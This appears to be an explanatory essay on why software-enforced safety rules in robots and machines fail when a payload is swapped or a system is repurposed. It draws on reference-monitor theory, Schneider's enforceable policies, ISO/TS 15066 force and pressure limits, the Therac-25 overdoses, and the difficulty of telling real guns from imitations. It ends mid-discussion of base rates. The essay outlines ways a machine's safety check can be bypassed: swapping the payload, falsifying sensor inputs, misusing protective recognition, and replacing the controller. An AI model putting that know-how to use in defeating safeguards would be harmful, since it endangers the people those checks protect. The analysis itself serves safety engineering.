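# Why software restrictions against harm fail when hardware is swapped or a system is repurposed

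## What a software restriction takes for granted

A software restriction is a rule in a machine's program, firmware (the low-level program stored in a device's own chips) or trained model that forbids certain actions. For example, a drone's firmware may keep it on the ground near an airport, and a factory robot's program may stop the arm when a person steps close. The rule governs the commands that the program issues. Whether a command hurts anyone also depends on many other things, such as the hardware and what the machine is used for, and people can change most of them without touching the program.

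Suppose a military school trains recruits with a robot. A mock gun mounted on the robot's arm emits a pulse of light, and the recruits wear vests that register a hit. The robot follows a recruit with its camera, aims, and pulls the trigger with a small motor. Its designers gave it a rule never to fire a weapon at a person. Before each shot, the program checks two conditions, and it blocks the shot if both the device in the mount is a weapon and the target is a person. The robot's settings list the device as a training light, so only the second condition is met, and the robot can fire at recruits as the training requires.

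Then someone replaces the mock gun with a real one on the same mount. Nobody edits the program, and the settings still list a training light. The camera detects a recruit, the arm aims, the test returns the same result as yesterday, and the motor pulls the trigger, killing the recruit. By the program's definitions, the robot has followed its rule, and its log would show one more permitted shot.

The training robot's code does exactly what its designers asked of it. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) studied a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses. They considered those accidents unusual because coding errors played a part. Most computer-related accidents, they wrote, come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions in the machine's surroundings. The robot's failure is of this more common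 kind, because its requirement left out the possibility that the object in the mount might change.

### The machine and its parts

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the cycle most such machines run on. Sensors take measurements, a controller interprets them and works out commands, actuators carry out the commands, and the resulting changes in the world produce new sensor signals.

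The controller is the computer and program that control what the machine does, and a software restriction is part of it. An actuator is a part that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor or a trigger mechanism. NIST defines it as the means by which a control system acts on its environment. The payload is the tool, weapon or load that the machine carries and acts through. In the example, the motors in the arm and at the trigger are actuators, and the gun is the payload.

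Robot makers leave the choice of payload to the customer. ISO's vocabulary standard, *Robotics* (2021), calls the device at the end of a robot's arm an "end-effector" and gives a gripper, a welding gun and a spray gun as examples. Its definition of an industrial robot includes the jointed arm, the controller and the means of programming, but a note excludes the end-effector from the arm. The end-effector is part of only the larger "robot system", so a robot can be complete under the standard without one.

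A robot's controller often has very little information about its payload. The *Payload Developer Guide* for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, defines a payload as any device attached to the robot, including an inert one with no connection to the robot's ports or network. Some payloads register themselves with the robot. The registration example in Boston Dynamics' *Payload Software Interface* supplies a name and a description, and the configuration values cover mass, centre of mass, moments of inertia and the boxes of space that the device fills. An operator with administrator rights then accepts the device. Spot needs the physical values to walk properly, but they do not establish what the device would do to a person in front of it, and the name and description are only what the developer typed.

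Other makers require less information. The operator of a Rainbow Robotics machine enters the add-on's mass and position by hand, according to the company's *Payload Setting*. The industrial arm described in Mecademic's *SetPayload* assumes a payload of zero kilograms by default, and users don't have to enter another figure. This is reasonable for balance and smooth motion, which is what the makers wanted the data for, but the data is almost no help in enforcing a rule about weapons.

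An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless a set condition holds. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2025) describes the usual factory case, a device that keeps the hazardous parts of a machine from working while the guard is open. On the training robot, an interlock could be a steel stop that holds the trigger motor still unless the mock gun's own casing pushes the stop aside. The stop would need no entry in the settings.

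The designers of the Therac-25, the radiation machine that Leveson and Turner studied, removed many of the hardware interlocks and left safe operation almost entirely to the software, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. They thereby gave up much of the protection that did not depend on the program. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Those backups may fail if the software does.

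A technology is dual use if it can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. An arm that can follow a running recruit well enough to give him useful practice can also follow him well enough to kill him, and no adjustment to the arm can remove the second ability while keeping the first. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone with physical access to a device to alter it or extract its secrets, and it comes in grades. The NIST security control *SR-9 Tamper Resistance and Detection* lists reverse engineering, modification and substitution among the threats that tamper resistance should counter. Swapping the guns is a substitution, but it is awkward to defend against because the designers included the mount so that people could change what it holds.

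### The reference monitor

Computer security's standard account of a trustworthy check dates from a study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson wrote it for a panel studying computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs to seize control of the operating system.

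It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program is allowed to do. Anderson pictures the list as a table, with the users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that carries out the check has to meet three conditions.

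1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always run. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

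These conditions are hard to meet together. Anderson applies them to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor, but it failed the second condition because it suspended that confinement whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A rule that exists only in the weights of a large trained model seems even further from meeting this standard, since it has no separate checking part to examine.

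The swapped gun still kills the recruit even if the training robot meets all three conditions perfectly. In that case, a tiny, verified, unalterable check sits between the aiming program and the trigger motor, and every command must pass it to reach the motor.

Anderson stated openly that the reference monitor assumes the system can identify its users, physical security protects the equipment, communications are safe, and the hardware works properly. He was not very concerned about hardware faults, because experience with large shared systems suggested that they had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. That was a fair assumption for a computer in a guarded building whose attacker sat at a terminal, but it doesn't suit a robot on a training ground, where the person to worry about may be the one who changes its parts.

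### What a monitor can forbid

Anderson's conditions describe a good check but don't specify which rules a check can enforce. Schneider answered that question in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for every mechanism that watches a running system's steps and stops the system when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms include reference monitors, firewalls, and most other enforcement mechanisms in operating systems and hardware.

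A run of the machine is a sequence of steps, σ. A policy P applies to a whole set of possible runs, Π, which either satisfies or violates it. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce P only if P meets three conditions.

- The policy judges each run by itself. There is a test p on single runs, and P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
- A bad beginning stays bad. If a finite run τ fails p, then τ followed by any continuation fails p as well. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
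- Every bad run has already failed p after some finite number of steps. Without this there would be no moment at which to stop it.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. A safety property requires that no "bad thing" happen during a run, where the bad thing is a pattern of steps and need not involve injury. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. No such monitor can enforce a rule that no information may leak from one variable to another, because whether a leak has occurred depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. Nor can it enforce a guarantee that no user waits forever, since any finite wait might still end.

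A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. Schneider noticed this, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) fully explained why. A monitor can observe some events that it cannot prevent, most obviously the ticking of a clock. It can block logins for three time units after a failure because it controls the logins, but it cannot guarantee that every request gets a delivery within three time units, because halting the system does not stop the clock.

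The following conclusion about the training robot is inferred from these results, and neither paper proves it. If the robot runs with the mock gun on Monday and the real one on Tuesday, the monitor receives the same sequence σ both times: person in view, device listed as a training light, arm on target, trigger command. The test p(σ) therefore gives the same result on both days. If it permits σ, the recruit dies on Tuesday, and if it forbids σ, there is no training on Monday. A monitor can forbid a harm that doesn't change the events it observes only by also forbidding harmless conduct that produces the same events. Schneider describes this tradeoff in general terms. Enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any looser policy it implies, but it may rule out acceptable runs too, and the strictest policy rules out everything.

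Giving the monitor more power to act does not help here, because it still has to detect something before it can respond. This also applies to the monitors in work by Ligatti and others, cited by Basin and colleagues, which can insert and suppress actions as well as halt the system.

Adding a sensor helps up to a point. If the mount weighs whatever sits in it, Monday and Tuesday may produce different sequences, and p can then treat them differently. The monitor can distinguish only what its inputs distinguish, and designers choose those inputs. But the rule now depends on the sensor being right and its signal arriving in time. A recoil sensor would tell the two guns apart, but only after the first shot.

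### Four routes to failure

Schneider also lists the conditions a monitor needs to enforce its rule in practice. The terms of the rule must cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. A ban on sending messages does little if the system can send them in a way the ban doesn't cover. The monitor's input must be correct and complete, and the system it watches must not be able to interfere with it. One can add a fourth condition, that the rule must still fit how people use the machine. Any of these conditions can fail, and the training robot can fail in four corresponding ways.

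The payload can change. If someone replaces a mock gun with a real one, the command that used to produce a flash of light now fires a bullet.

A software restriction can fail because the machine's information is wrong. Suppose the designers add a sensor to distinguish real guns from mock ones, and it reports a mock gun when a real one is mounted. The program then applies a sensible rule correctly, but to a false report.

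Someone can use a protective function to cause harm. The robot can recognise medics so that it never aims at them during an exercise, but an attacker could use the same ability to find and attack them. The recognition would still work as designed and identify medics correctly.

If someone removes the test from the controller's program, or puts a different computer in charge of the same motors, the arm still aims as well as it did before, because the rule was only in the program.

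Tamper resistance mainly protects the controller. It makes the program harder to change but doesn't make the gun any harder to swap. Even if a maker sealed the robot's computer so well that nobody ever changed its program, it would fire the swapped gun just as an unsealed computer would.

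## Why a permitted command becomes harmful when a part is changed

Any safety guarantee for a controller depends on assumptions about the machine's parts, such as what is in the mount, how much it weighs and what shape it is. If those assumptions hold, harm stays below the limit the designers accept. Someone who replaces a part can make the assumptions false without changing the program.

### The conditional guarantee

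Let c be a command, let h be the hardware that carries it out, and let f(c, h) be the worst harm that can follow. A software restriction confines the program to a set C of permitted commands. The guarantee is then:

f(c, h) ≤ H, for every c in C and every h that satisfies A.

The restriction applies only to commands. Even a perfect reference monitor guarantees only that no command outside the permitted set gets through, and it has no control over the hardware. When someone changes the tool, commands that were permitted from the start have different physical effects.

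The guarantee is that if the mount holds a training light, firing injures nobody. This remains true after someone fits a real gun, but it no longer applies to the robot on the field. Changing the part does not necessarily cause harm, since a softer tool could make the machine safer than before. But the owner no longer has a reason to expect safety, and may not learn whether the robot is still safe until there is an accident.

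A good safety record has the same weakness. Ten thousand uneventful exercises with the mock gun are evidence about f for one value of h. That evidence applies to new hardware only as far as the new hardware resembles the old in the properties that determine how much harm a command does. A log of commands does not record those properties.

The size of the effect depends on the machine. One can estimate it from the energy of the projectile for a trigger motor, and from the pressure of the tool on skin for a robot arm.

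### One "fire" command, three projectiles

A projectile of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy E = ½mv². The same trigger motor could fire any of the three guns below. The projectile masses and speeds are round figures for illustration, and real ones vary with the gun and the ammunition.

- An airsoft pellet, a small plastic ball for mock combat, weighs 0.2 g and flies at 100 m/s. Its energy is ½ × 0.0002 × 100² = 1 joule.
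- A paintball weighs 3 g and flies at 90 m/s. Its energy is ½ × 0.003 × 90², or about 12 joules.
- A pistol bullet weighs 8 g and flies at 360 m/s. Its energy is ½ × 0.008 × 360², or about 518 joules.

The bullet has 518 times the energy of the pellet because it is 40 times as heavy and 3.6 times as fast, and energy increases with the square of speed. The bullet is less than three times as heavy as the paintball, so most of the 43-fold difference in their energy comes from speed.

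The command is the same in all three cases and has no intermediate settings, so a program cannot fire a pistol at one five-hundredth of its strength. If h is a pistol pointed at a person, only holding fire keeps harm below any sensible H, so a rule that ever lets the robot shoot at people depends entirely on A.

Harm depends on the area of contact as well as the energy delivered. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle concentrates the energy at pressures above 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and causes sharp pain, while the foam ball stays below 50 and causes dull pain or none. Swapping in a part that touches a smaller area can therefore make a machine more dangerous without adding any energy.

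### A robot arm with a new tool

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets limits for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In its "power and force limiting" mode, a moving robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below the maximums for that part of the body. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that nobody can rule out collisions in this kind of work, so the aim is to keep the strain on people low and tolerable.

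The limits come largely from measurements of pain. Zanella and colleagues describe a University of Mainz project that measured pain thresholds at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Zimmermann (2024) reports in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* that the load limit is based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold, so some people will feel pain at a permitted load. The limit is higher during the first half-second of contact. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 280 newtons during that time and 140 newtons after it.

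A controller sets speeds, so engineers have to turn the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation as follows.

1. Treat the robot as a single mass m₁ moving at speed v towards a body part of mass m₂, which is at rest. Treat the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.
2. The tissue is under the greatest strain at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂).
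3. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) is the "reduced mass" of the pair. The lost energy has gone into the spring.
4. A spring that pushes back with force F holds energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to ½μv² and solving for the speed gives v = F/√(μk).

With F at its limit, v is the fastest speed at which the robot may hit that part of the body.

Suppose that an arm's moving parts weigh 16 kg and that it carries a blunt tool of 2 kg. The specification estimates m₁ as half the moving mass plus the payload, which makes 10 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reprint its figures for the human body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass is 40 kg. The reduced mass is then (10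 × 40)/(10 + 40) = 8 kg, and the permitted speed is

v = 140/√(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.31 m/s.

At that speed the chest compresses by 5.6 mm and absorbs about 0.39 joules, less than half the energy of the airsoft pellet.

Software can enforce a limit like this very well. Zanella and colleagues review "safety filters", which adjust each command as little as possible to keep the robot within its limits, and "energy tanks", which give the controller a fixed amount of energy to use. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) bases that amount directly on the specification's energy limit. Some of these methods mathematically guarantee that the arm will stay under a given limit, but that limit depends on someone's description of the tool and the body it might hit.

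Now someone replaces the blunt tool with one of the same weight that ends in a narrow edge, 10 mm long and 1 mm wide. No term in the formula has changed, so it still gives 0.31 m/s and a peak force of 140 newtons, which is within the force limit.

Pressure is force divided by contact area, p = F/a. The specification lists separate pressure limits for each region of the body. Zanella and colleagues note that its force figures typically assume a contact area of at most 1 cm². Over 1 cm², the chest's force limit of 140 newtons gives a pressure of 140 newtons per square centimetre, which serves here as a rough pressure limit. The edge has an area of only 0.1 cm², so the same force produces 1,400 newtons per square centimetre, ten times the rough limit and more than the needle's pressure. Even if the true limit were several times higher than the estimate, the edge would exceed it.

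To bring the pressure back down, the arm would have to slow to about 0.03 m/s, because the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. The tool's weight matters much less. If the new tool is blunt but weighs 10 kg instead of 2 kg, the permitted speed falls only from 0.31 to 0.25 m/s. Robot makers often ask for the tool's mass, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a sharp tip. A low general speed limit does not solve this either. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a draft of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 includes a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. The arm with the edge would reach the estimated pressure limit at an eighth of that speed.

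The calculation shows that a robot can stay within its force limit while far exceeding the pressure limit. It is a rough calculation and does not predict a wound, because it treats tissue as a spring of constant stiffness. A narrow edge sinks in further than a blunt one and may cut the tissue, in which case the spring model no longer applies. Researchers are still collecting data on such injuries. For example, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) uses pig tissue to find thresholds for shearing contacts on the hand and fingers.

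Matching the speed closely to one tool makes a later swap more dangerous. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the real contact area where engineers know it, which would let a tool with a contact area of 2 cm² move twice as fast. This is a sensible gain in productivity while that tool stays on, but it removes the margin that the cautious setting left for other tools. If someone then fits the narrow edge without changing the speed, the force is 280 newtons and the pressure 2,800 newtons per square centimetre, both twice what they would be at the cautious setting.

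### Collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots

Manufacturers sell light, rounded arms with built-in force sensing as "collaborative robots", or cobots. Under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, only an application can count as collaborative, although the name "cobot" suggests that the arm itself is safe around people. Zanella and colleagues explain that the change was made because people who believed cobots were safe by design were taking inadequate precautions. The standard's new title refers to "industrial robot applications and robot cells". ISO kept the same contact limits but moved them from ISO/TS 15066 into an annex of the standard.

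In the speed formula, the body part determines F, k and m₂, and the tool contributes to m₁ and determines the contact area. The arm alone therefore can't qualify for the label, because testing it without the tool doesn't show how hard the tool will press on skin.

The permitted speed also depends on the arm's surroundings. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi give a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg for a worker's hand. If the same arm with its blunt tool hits a hand that is free to move away, the contact is brief, the 280-newton limit applies, and the permitted speed is about 1.36 m/s. If the hand rests against a bench, it cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues treat this case by letting m₂ go to infinity, which makes μ equal to the robot's full 10 kg, and they apply the stricter limit for sustained contact. The permitted speed is then 0.16 m/s. Pushing a bench under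 the arm therefore cuts the safe speed by a factor of more than eight, even though the robot, tool and program are unchanged.

H is uncertain even before anyone changes a part, partly because engineers do not always agree on which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) considers a hard, very short impact on a body part that cannot move away. This counts as sustained contact under one definition in the specification, because the body part is trapped, but as brief contact under another, because it ends so quickly. The paper sets out four ways to carry out the assessment. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, also call most of the specification's limits preliminary.

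Attaching the guarantee to the application is still an improvement because it puts A in writing. The people who assemble the application have to state which tool, task and layout they have checked. If someone changes the tool, the old check no longer applies and somebody has to repeat it. But the standard only requires people to do this. It does not make the arm slow down when a worker fits a new tool and forgets to repeat the check, or decides not to.

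Within the software, designers can protect themselves only by choosing C so cautiously that the guarantee holds for a wider range of hardware. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations already do something like this for bodies and surroundings. They lack sensors that can reliably identify which body part is at risk, so their speed is set for the worst case considered possible. Doing the same for tools would soon make the arm very slow. For the narrow edge against a hand on a bench, with the same rough conversion from force to pressure, the permitted speed would be about 1.6 centimetres per second. Few factories would buy an arm that always moved so slowly, and a knife or a drill bit would require an even lower speed. At the limit, the owner never switches the robot on, which Zanella and colleagues mention as a trivial way to meet the standards.

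### The Therac-25

A manufacturer can also make A false by moving a program to a machine with different hardware. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did this with the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner used lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files to reconstruct what followed.

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to treat tumours in two modes. For tumours near the surface, it used the electrons directly, with magnets sweeping the beam to spread it to a safe concentration. For deeper ones, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays and evened out the X-ray beam with a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed about a hundred times the electron current. A rotating turntable moved each mode's accessories into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was meant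 to stay off.

What the command "beam on" did to the patient depended on the turntable's position. The same strong current that produced a treatment with the filter in place could produce a massive overdose without it.

AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 together. Both were versions of older CGR machines that could work without a computer. The computer only added convenience, and the companies kept the hardware interlocks of the older designs. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored electron-beam scanning, as well as mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 on its own, for computer control from the start, and decided not to duplicate all of these protections.

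Much of the software was old, however. A single programmer developed it over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL's engineers borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for the electron mode. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about these routines until after the accidents. When AECL analysed the new machine's safety in 1983, it left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no reason for the figure.

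### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people, although a small part of the body can survive much more. Leveson and Turner give the prescribed dose for two of the six patients.

| Date and place | Prescribed (rads) | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | – | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
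| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | – | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | – | No figure; much lower than in the later Yakima case | Needed surgery and skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed in three limbs; died after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | – | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died after three weeks |
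| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose |

The estimates are rough. Clinics that reproduced the fault measured very different doses, partly because the software set different starting pulse rates on different machines.

The two accidents in Tyler came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen. The fault occurred when an operator did all this within about eight seconds.

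1. A keyboard task stored her choice of mode and energy in a variable that several other tasks shared.
2. The data-entry task read one half of the variable while it still held the X-ray choice. It looked up the matching beam settings and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The program should have watched for edits while it waited for the magnets. It did so only while a certain flag was on, and the waiting routine switched that flag off at the end of its first run. The program ignored every edit after that.
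4. A separate task read the other half of the variable, which now held the electron choice, and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The machine now combined the beam settings for X-rays with the accessories for electrons. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software had no check that compared the two. The screen displayed the electron prescription and the words "beam ready".

The chambers that measured the dose became saturated in the intense beam and gave a low reading. In the March accident, the console showed 6 of 202 units delivered and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The machine treated the fault as a minor pause. Such pauses were common, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second burst as he was trying to get up. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or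 hear him. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault, and had to practise before he could type the correction fast enough to trigger it.

A different piece of code caused the last overdose, in Yakima. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, so the program skipped the check, and the beam came on at full energy while the turntable was still in the position for the alignment light.

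The causes of the other three overdoses remain unknown. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents, which limits what can be known about how AECL developed and tested the software. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a switch failure it could not reproduce, replaced the switch logic, and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later cited that claim to explain why they had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

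### Why the Therac-20 injured nobody

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago that used a Therac-20 for teaching, heard about the Tyler accidents. Whenever a new class of students started using the centre's machine, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. New students made many odd mistakes at the console and found creative ways to correct them. Borger experimented with their editing sequences, found that certain ones blew the fuses, and traced the problem to the same bug that had caused the deaths in Tyler.

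On the Therac-20, the bug was a nuisance, because independent circuits monitored the scanning of the beam and prevented it from turning on in the wrong state. For the same command c, the outcome f(c, h) was a blown fuse on the Therac-20 and a fatal dose on the Therac-25. The borrowed routines had always assumed that the hardware would stop a bad beam. Nobody had needed to write this assumption down while the circuits were there, and the blown fuses looked like an electrical fault. Leveson and Turner write that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

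The two machines differed in accelerator design, maximum energy and much of their software, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But Borger found that the same kind of editing triggered the same bug, and that a known circuit stopped the beam. This makes the hardware a convincing explanation for the difference in outcome.

A company reused old routines, left out some hardware to avoid duplication, and trusted a safety record that was partly due to that hardware. No attacker was involved. Leveson and Turner also saw software replacing hardware backups in commercial aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapon systems.

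Several people had asked for a physical check before the worst accidents. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended that a device independent of the computer verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November. AECL did not install it, and four more overdoses followed. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. The final repairs made the hardware check the assumptions that the program had relied on. They included an independent sensor for the turntable's position, an interlock that blocked X-ray mode unless the target and filter were in place, and a circuit that shut the machine down after a single excessive pulse.

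The Therac-25 case supports the conditional guarantee, but debugging alone could have made this machine safer, unlike the training robot. A correct program would have prevented at least the Tyler accidents and the second Yakima accident.

The case is also weak evidence about people who swap parts on purpose, because nobody at these hospitals altered the machine. The known faults occurred only when an operator acted within a narrow window of time, and the clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Someone who fits a real gun to a training robot can cause harm without such a coincidence, so the rarity of these accidents does not show how often deliberate swaps will cause harm.

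The Therac-20's circuits guarded against faults, and hospitals had no reason to protect the circuits from their own staff. The repairs to the Therac-25 had a similar limit. An interlock that checks whether the filter is in position would accept the wrong filter in the right position. The pulse circuit was more likely to catch that substitution because it responded to the radiation itself.

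## When the machine cannot tell a real weapon from a mock one

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), every robot has a rule that it may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A roboticist named Leebig still uses a security chief's own robots to poison him. One robot can put poison in a drink without knowing that anyone will drink it, and another can serve the drink without knowing what is in it. Leebig also tells a household robot to detach its arm and hand it to a woman who is quarrelling with her husband, and she kills her husband with it. The detective concludes that the rule forbids only what a robot knows to be harmful. Leebig also plans warships with robot brains, which would attack other ships without recognising that people were aboard.

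The rule stays the same throughout the story, but each robot applies it to a description of its actions that leaves out the harm. The training robot could fail the same way if its designers divided the work among several programs. One program labels the device in the mount, another aims, and a third pulls the trigger if the label is "mock". The third program doesn't check the gun itself, so if a real gun is labeled "mock", the program kills a recruit while following its rule exactly.

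In the original example, the label came from a settings file that nobody had updated. An obvious improvement is to give the robot a camera so it can check the gun itself.

### What a camera can see

A program can use a camera image to estimate a gun's shape, size, colour and markings, and to see who brought it. Whether the gun can fire depends on its mechanism and ammunition, which are inside the gun and not visible in the image.

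Manufacturers often make imitation guns look as realistic as they can. *Toy Guns* (Carter, Sapp and Stephens, 1990), a study that the US Congress ordered, sorted imitations into toys, pneumatic guns and replicas. Pneumatic guns use air or gas pressure to fire BBs, pellets or paintballs. Replicas are full-size reproductions of real firearms, and a good one differs from the original mainly in being unable to fire, which a camera cannot see. In an interview with the radio programme Texas Standard, the reporter Alain Stephens said that gun companies had sold branding and schematics to toy makers to help them make realistic imitations. An investigation file from the Ohio Attorney General (2025) includes the sales page for a BB pistol called the Glock 17 and Glock's own page for the 9 mm pistol of the same name.

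Even a mount that weighs the gun could not tell a metal replica from an original of the same weight. Software that tries to recognise gun parts in 3D-printing files has a related problem because it also relies on shape. A correct label can later become wrong, because people can convert some replicas to fire. Some countries restrict those models for that reason.

### Orange tips

A marking might help the machine tell a mock weapon from a real one. Since 1988, US law has required toy and imitation firearms to have a blaze-orange plug in the barrel, no more than 6 millimetres from the muzzle. BB guns do not need one, according to Texas Public Radio (2016).

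The marking doesn't work very well even on guns that have it. Carter and colleagues cite a government-funded visibility test in which marked pistols were "practically indistinguishable from a real pistol" under the test conditions. They also found real handguns from six manufacturers on sale with red or orange front sights, which help the shooter aim quickly, so an officer who glimpses orange near a muzzle may be looking at a real gun.

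Some toy guns are sold without the marking. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported two close calls between police and youths in Oxnard, California, where an ice cream vendor was selling unmarked cap guns for $2. People can also easily remove or cover the marking. Carter and colleagues describe a man who robbed twelve shops in Clearwater, Florida, with a water pistol whose orange parts he had hidden.

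Those cases involve toys mistaken for real guns. For the training robot, the more dangerous mistake is to treat a real gun as a toy, and the marking is no better at preventing that, because anyone can paint a real gun's muzzle orange. If the robot's program accepted orange as proof that a gun was a mock one, it would be easier to deceive than a program that ignored colour.

### How well trained people do

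Police officers handle guns every day and have strong reasons to identify them correctly. Carter and colleagues surveyed 699 large police agencies and received 458 usable replies. The agencies reported 252 cases between January 1985 and September 1989 in which officers used force because they believed an imitation gun was real, and another 1,128 in which officers warned or threatened to use force. Only 35 of the 252 cases involved replicas. The rest involved toys, pneumatic guns and starter's pistols, so an imitation does not have to be an exact copy to deceive an officer.

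A deputy in Rancho Cucamonga, California, was searching a school at night after a report of armed prowlers. A man came towards him holding what looked like a large automatic pistol, took up a shooting stance and appeared to fire. The deputy shot him dead, then kicked the gun away and heard that it was plastic. The man had been playing Laser Tag, a game that uses pulses of light, much like the recruits' exercise.

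An officer in San Francisco who owned two Colt Python revolvers still mistook a pellet gun for one. He killed a burglar in a high school, certain that the burglar had pointed a Python at him, and learned of his mistake when he saw that the gun had broken apart on the floor.

Newer figures are scarce. In 2003, the US General Accounting Office's *Information Generally Not Available on Toy Gun Issues* found almost no data on toy guns in crime apart from the 1990 study. According to a later count given by Texas Standard, police killed about 153 people who were holding toy guns, over a period of years.

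None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody counted the imitations that officers recognised correctly or the real guns they took for toys. Many of the encounters also happened in poor light and lasted only seconds, whereas a robot's camera could examine a stationary gun for as long as its designers chose.

The officers were also following a policy. Everyone Carter and colleagues interviewed about training said police must assume that every gun is real. One training scenario has a suspect call out that his gun is a toy and then shoot the officer who relaxes. Some of the 252 cases therefore reflect a decision to risk mistaking a fake gun for a real one, because the opposite mistake is worse. If the training robot followed the same policy, it would refuse to fire any mock gun that looked real, and the school could train only with guns that looked fake.

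### Why most alarms are false

A designer who wants realistic training has to let the robot accept some guns and reject others. Suppose a recognition program inspects 100,000 devices, of which 100 are real weapons. The program raises an alarm for 95% of the real weapons and, by mistake, for 5% of the mock ones.

- There are 100 real weapons. The program raises an alarm for 95 and passes 5.
- There are 99,900 mock weapons. The program raises an alarm for 4,995 and passes 94,905.

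That makes 5,090 alarms, and only 95 of them are for real weapons. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(real | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019.

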